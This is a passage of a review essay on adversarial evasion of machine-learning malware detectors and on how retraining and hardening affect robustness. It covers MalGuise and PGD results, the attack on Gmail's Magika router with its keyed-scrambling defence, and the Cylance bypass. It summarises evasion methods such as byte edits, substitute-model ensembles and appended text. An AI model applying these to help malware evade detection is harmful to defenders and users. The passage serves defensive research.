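Altering only the new malware reduced the attack's success by 60% with almost no loss of recall. This took 3.2 times as long as training the undefended detector, though the reported time seems to leave out the 0.24 hours for training the starting model. Including that time raises the ratio to 4.2, but the total is still only an hour.

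Altering the old malware too increased the time needed 76.8-fold. Making altered versions of old files took 17.66 of the 18.40 hours, even with 30 processes running in parallel. A defender who updates once a month could still do this, since it takes less than 3% of the month. The old files don't change, so the defender could reuse their altered versions in later months, although these would then target an outdated model.

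The loss of recall is a far better reason to avoid this version. Multiplying recall by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of how much malware each detector would catch if attackers altered all of it. The estimate is 61% for the undefended detector, 66% after altering new malware only, and 30% after altering both, so the most heavily hardened detector would catch about half as much as the undefended one.

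Li, Akil and Bertino attribute the loss to MalGuise's changes, which are specific to each program, so the altered old files resemble neither unaltered old malware nor new malware. But the way they built the training set may be just as important. They replaced the original files with the altered ones, so this version apparently trained only on altered malware. When they altered only the new malware, the unaltered old malware stayed in the training set and recall hardly changed. Kozak and colleagues' incremental update also left out unaltered malware, and it did poorly at a strict threshold.

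Training against PGD also replaces the originals, but PGD changes each pixel by at most 2 levels, so the images stay almost the same. The result for MalGuise is therefore evidence against replacing old malware with altered versions. Adding altered versions to the originals, as most earlier experiments did, might well have preserved recall.

The attacks also differed in when they made the training examples. PGD made new ones against the current model for every batch, while MalGuise made all of its examples in advance against the undefended detector. Li, Akil and Bertino didn't repeat the MalGuise attack and train again, so they may have underestimated how well this kind of hardening can work.

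An earlier test of AdvDA supports the idea that a few altered new files can be enough. Li, Iyengar and colleagues disguised all the malware from September 2024 with an encryption tool. Adding 20 files disguised the same way to 100 ordinary ones from August improved accuracy on the September files by 11%. But the tool didn't adapt its output to the detector, so this was an easier problem than MalGuise.

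### Protection against one attack only

PGD still evaded both detectors hardened against MalGuise 100% of the time. MalGuise evaded the six detectors hardened against PGD between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector. None of these differences is convincing, because MalGuise's success rate varied widely from month to month, with standard deviations of 7 to 14 percentage points.

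The likely reason is that the attacks change the image in different ways. Suppose an image has 3,136 pixels. Changing every pixel by 2 levels adds up to 6,272 levels. An edit to the program might change only 60 pixels, but by 100 levels each, for a total of 6,000. A detector that has learned to ignore changes of 2 levels hasn't been trained on changes of 100. This fits the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose PGD examples didn't protect a Windows malware detector against attacks on real programs.

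Li, Akil and Bertino conclude that no single defence works against both attacks, but they trained each defence on only one kind and didn't try mixing the two. Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on three attacks together, which protected it fairly evenly against all three but reduced its recall somewhat.

Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two detectors, each hardened against one of the two attacks, and flagging any file that either detector flags. As with EXE-scanner, which uses the same rule, false alarms would add up.

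### Which files the attacks started from

Comparing attack success between detectors is difficult because each one catches different malware. Li, Akil and Bertino therefore attacked only files that all nine detectors caught before any alteration. This makes the comparison fair but leaves only 54 to 541 files, depending on the month and the FPR. The smallest set came from September, when only 54 of 1,337 malicious files were caught by all nine detectors at an FPR of 0.5%.

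Altering only new malware gave a success rate of 5.1%, and altering old malware too gave 3.2%. That difference of 1.9 points is the change a single evasion makes on a set of 54 files. Altering both had the lowest success rate in 12 of 15 combinations of month and FPR, but the three results for each month come from the same model and many of the same files, so they are far from independent. The study also has only one model per method and month, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

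The files were also unusually easy to detect, because the selection kept only those caught by a detector with a recall of 31.3%. They probably included few borderline cases, and MalGuise would presumably succeed more often on malware that the detectors barely catch. Leaving the weakest detector out of the selection would have given a larger and more typical set for comparing the other eight.

The harmless files have no dates, so Li, Akil and Bertino divided them between old and new at random, and the test contains no drift in harmless software. They set each threshold on about 2,000 old harmless files, so at an FPR of 0.5%, about ten files determine the threshold. They don't report how many false alarms the detectors raised on the new harmless files.

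### What the images hide

MalGuise's success rate of 12.9% against the undefended detector is surprisingly low. On the same set of commonly detected malware, it evaded MalConv over 90% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that the detector resists the attack partly because its image network, pretrained on photographs, responds more to overall patterns than to small local changes, and partly because AdvDA aligns old and new files.

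Shrinking the image could explain much of the resistance, even without alignment. If one pixel stands for hundreds of bytes, changing a few of them may hardly affect the pixel. Attacking an ordinary classifier given the same images would show how much AdvDA contributes, but all nine detectors in the study use AdvDA.

Another result suggests that sparse changes aren't the whole explanation. Encryption alters most of a program's bytes, yet when Li and Bertino encrypted the September malware, AdvDA's accuracy on images fell by only about one point. Most of the test files were harmless, so recall could have fallen by around four points, but even that is small. Perhaps encrypted programs look unlike the harmless files in this collection, most of which probably aren't encrypted.

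The images also discard information that helps with detection. In tests by Li, Iyengar and colleagues, AdvDA with 20 new labels was 88.6% accurate on images and 96.6% accurate on graphs of the programs' control flow. MalGuise changes that control flow, so the graph version of AdvDA could be easier for it to evade despite being more accurate. The hardening results for images may not apply to the graph version.

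### Continued or fresh training

None of the nine configurations is a hardened model trained from scratch, so the study can't show whether starting from the adapted model improves the result, worsens it or only saves time. The image experiments of Wang and colleagues don't show this either, because every method started from the same kind of undefended model.

The missing comparison would not take long to run. Hardening with PGD took about an hour per month, so even doubling the training time for a model trained on altered files from the beginning would add only a few hours over the five months. Both models would need the same files and the same total amount of training. Training a third model from the previous month's hardened version, using only new files, would test incremental training directly.

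It is also unclear how long the protection lasts, because each hardened detector was tested only on malware from the following month. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines longer periods, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Detectors trained on one year's apps became less accurate under attack as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on all the apps collected so far reduced this loss, but detectors still resisted attacks less well than they had on apps from their own training year. These attacks changed feature vectors and targeted a simple substitute model, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly real attackers would be able to evade a hardened detector again.

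## Evidence from detectors in use

Vendors publish little about how they update their products, and no public evidence compares full retraining with incremental training on the same detector in use. In the most detailed account, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked one part of Gmail's attachment scanning and then worked with Google to fix it. They also tested whether retraining the same network without adding data protects it.

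### Retraining Gmail's file router

Gmail first compares an attachment with known signatures, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. Magika, an open-source neural network from Google, is one of the programs that identify the type. It doesn't detect malware itself, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that can't recognise the threat.

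Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Gmail ran the same weights that anyone could download, so attackers could work out offline which bytes to change. Nasr and colleagues tested this attack on 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. When they changed ten bytes per file, Magika misidentified the type of about 90% of the files. When they also required the files to stay valid, which they tested on seven formats, the attack needed 13 bytes.

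They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own, with Google's permission. They had to get around other checks as well, and had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. The attack is therefore possible, but one file is little evidence of how often it would work.

The simplest defence tested was to run a private copy of Magika, retrained with a different random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training files, but the design and the kind of data stay the same. Adversarial examples with ten changed bytes, built against one such network, fooled another only 35% of the time.

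Most of this protection disappears if the attacker also retrains. Nasr and colleagues trained several substitute networks with different seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Such changes probably exploit something that every network, including the private one, learns from this kind of data. One additional substitute helped noticeably, and with more, the attack became nearly as successful as a direct attack on the private network. Making the private network read slightly different parts of each file had the same weakness. With enough substitutes (the researchers trained up to 4,096), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

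Full retraining on the same data is therefore not a defence by itself, but it can look like one if the defender tests only with old adversarial examples. Suppose a defender adds adversarial examples to the training data, retrains from scratch, and sees the old attack's success rate fall from 90% to 35%. The new seed alone could account for the whole drop. To find out, the defender needs to compare the result with a model retrained with a new seed but without the adversarial examples, a control that Kozak and colleagues' flip counts also lacked. An incremental update presumably gets less of this temporary benefit, because it starts from the weights that the attacker has already exploited.

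### A secret key

Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, using files altered to fool the public network. Training on changes of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, tripling the errors, and training on 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. Changes larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time. The researchers didn't pursue the method further.

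The recommended defence scrambles the bytes before the network reads them, using a secret key and AES, a standard encryption method. AES normally repeats its scrambling step at least ten times, but the defence runs it only once because repeating it made the network much less accurate. Scrambling once leaves enough of a pattern for the network to identify file types, while an attacker without the key can't predict what the network will receive.

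An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded against this defence only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

A network trained on plain bytes can't interpret scrambled ones, so this defence requires training a new model. Attackers can imitate retraining with a new seed by training more networks of their own, but this defence also uses a key, and there are far too many possible keys to try.

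The defence doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the private model and its key, or one who can test large numbers of files against Gmail itself. It also may not work for malware detectors. Nasr and colleagues think it works for identifying file types because they differ so much from one another, and warn that it could make a model much less accurate on harder tasks.

### Correcting false alarms one at a time

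Raff and colleagues' 2020 study of passive-aggressive updates started from a problem in a real product that detects malicious macros (small programs inside Office documents). The detector kept flagging 58 harmless documents, most of them from two commercial financial tools that customers relied on, and several new versions of the model made the same mistakes. Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped, because some of the documents scored close to 100%. An allowlist of exact files didn't work either, because a document changes every time someone saves it.

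The product's boosted trees caught 99.65% of malicious documents in a large test set at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but they flagged all 58 of the difficult harmless documents. Raff and colleagues simulated replacing the trees with their MalConv-style network and correcting it after each false alarm. They used about 1.1 million documents and presented the 58 difficult ones in 200 random orders.

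Without corrections, the network flagged 34 of the 58 documents. With passive-aggressive corrections, it flagged 2.5 on average and never more than five, while with ordinary gradient steps it still flagged at least 13. A few corrections were enough, probably because many of the documents came from the same two tools.

The corrections also lowered the scores of other documents. At the original threshold, recall fell from 58% to 28%, and the FPR fell from 0.1% to about 0.001%. Resetting the threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% brought recall back to 58%, with all 58 documents still classified correctly. The customer doesn't have to share any documents with the vendor, only the changed weights, which take up a few kilobytes.

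The larger drop in detection comes from switching models, because the network catches 58% of malicious documents while the trees catch nearly all of them. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest switching only customers who have such false alarms to the network, and switching them back when a new version of the trees handles their documents correctly. The local corrections would then handle these false alarms until the next global update.

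Customers can also make mistakes, such as reporting a malicious document as harmless. The software therefore receives a summary of the training data as 1,024 clusters. Before accepting a correction, it uses these clusters to estimate how much worse the model would become overall, and it can reject the correction if the damage is too great. It always compares the result with the original model, so a series of small corrections can't do serious damage unnoticed. When Raff and colleagues deliberately swapped labels, the estimates closely matched how much worse the model actually became.

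Raff and colleagues did not study how to stop attackers, which is a different problem. A company that sells financial software does not want to trigger the detector again, so its next documents will probably resemble the corrected ones. But an attacker whose file is blocked can alter it in a different way and try again, so five corrections that fix 58 similar documents might stop only five versions of a malicious one.

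Correcting a false alarm may help an attacker, because it lowers the scores of all documents that resemble the harmless one. Malware that imitates the financial tool's documents could then go undetected. The safeguard might not catch this, since errors on a few documents hardly change the model's overall performance.

### Changes to two antivirus products

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that adding certain text to malware could get it past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, gives a success rate of about 85%. The vendor measured 50% in its own tests.

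Cylance had a patch three days after the disclosure. Its owner, BlackBerry (2019), said it had added checks for manipulated features, strengthened the model so that it could detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. SecurityWeek reported that the company had already updated its cloud systems and would update the software on customers' computers over the next few days.

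The speed is not enough to determine how BlackBerry changed the model. It could have retrained the network without the fragile features, or removed their influence and fine-tuned the rest. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the reported text but doubted that it would stop all similar attacks, because attackers could probably still exploit the remaining features. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the company asked the testing firm SE Labs to check the fix. Testing the patched product as a whole can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the other two changes.

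In late 2018, Microsoft added monotonic models, whose scores can't fall when an attacker adds features, to the existing models in its antivirus. Another model combines all their outputs. The monotonic models catch less malware overall, but they catch some files that the others miss because of harmless-looking features. Microsoft reported in 2019 that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other detector blocked.

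This is good evidence that an added detector can be useful at scale, though the figure is the vendor's own and doesn't include a false positive rate. The figure also doesn't show how much of the malware was designed to fool machine learning. One of Microsoft's examples is malware with a valid digital signature, which also makes a program look legitimate to Windows and its users.

### Old malware that passes again

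Abusnaina (2022), in *Studying the Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection Models*, argues that regular retraining can cause detectors to miss malware they used to catch. The argument draws on simulations that first trained models on Windows malware from 2017 and 2018, then retrained them on all the malware collected so far as new files arrived through September 2020.

Without retraining, a model that counts byte values detected 89.9% of new malware. It detected 98.2% with weekly retraining (91 updates) and 97.6% with retraining every three months (six updates). But after 21 months of updates, the share of harmless files it classified correctly had fallen from 96.9% to 90.1%. For another model, which used the relocation records in program files, that share fell from 96.4% to 82.0%.

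Abusnaina didn't compare the models at a fixed false positive rate, so they may have flagged more files of both kinds, malicious and harmless. The set of harmless files also stayed the same while the malware set grew. A higher threshold or newer harmless files might have removed much of the loss.

A vendor could avoid these false alarms by training only on recent malware, but the detector might then stop detecting older malware. Abusnaina looked for signs of this by resubmitting 5,783 malicious files from before 2019 to VirusTotal. VirusTotal normally returns a stored report for a file it has seen before, so Abusnaina first made a trivial change to each file that left its function intact. Fewer engines than before detected the altered file in 49.7% of cases, more did in 2.4%, and the number stayed the same in the rest. In one case, 33 engines had detected a file in 2013, but only five detected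 the altered version in 2021.

Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but nobody observed how the vendors had trained their models. The trivial change may have caused some of the losses, because engines that had recognised the exact file could not recognise the altered one. Vendors may also have retired old signatures. Scanning the altered and unaltered versions on the same day would show how much the change mattered. The count includes every decrease, even when only one engine changed its verdict.

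Engines detected malware from 2020 much better than older malware, which is consistent with forgetting, but they did worst on files from 2015 to 2018. If vendors had simply discarded their oldest data first, the engines should have done worst on files from before 2015.

Abusnaina also found 514 cases in which malware with the same extracted features reappeared. This resembles the retrograde attack that Rahman and colleagues describe. However, the engines still detected the malware, so these cases aren't examples of successful evasion through forgetting.

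### What vendors don't publish

Vendors keep most details of their update schedules private. In 2020, Raff and colleagues described quarterly model updates as typical for corporate antivirus products. CrowdStrike's 2024 *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* states that the machine-learning models on customers' computers change only when the company releases a new version of its software. Other detection content can change much faster. Neither source states whether a new model is trained from scratch or from the old weights.

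Vendors also don't disclose which old files they keep or how they select training data. This selection can depend on other detectors. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018), a presentation on Microsoft's defences, describes using a combination of models to remove attack traffic from the training data. Outsiders who retrained a published model on public files wouldn't reproduce that process.

Even testing a product directly reveals only its final verdict. Microsoft has described combining several layers of machine learning with behaviour monitoring and hand-written rules. If such a product starts to catch an adversarial example, the vendor may have retrained a model, added a signature or changed a rule. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted the attacks well and that some others on VirusTotal were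 highly vulnerable, but its results can't show whether update methods contributed to this difference.

Outside tests are harder to interpret when a detector relies on cloud checks. Microsoft points out that attackers have to test malware against its cloud models where the company can watch. It can then respond while they are still experimenting, whereas most simulated attacks run against a detector that stays the same until the attack ends.

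It is also unclear how often attackers deliberately target the model. Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which real attackers used gradient-based methods to harm a production system, and they mention the usual explanation that easier methods are available. Raff and colleagues say that simpler methods usually meet attackers' needs. But vendors may never record a successful evasion, and when they do find one, they may be unable to tell whether the attacker targeted the model or happened to produce a file it had never learned to recognise.
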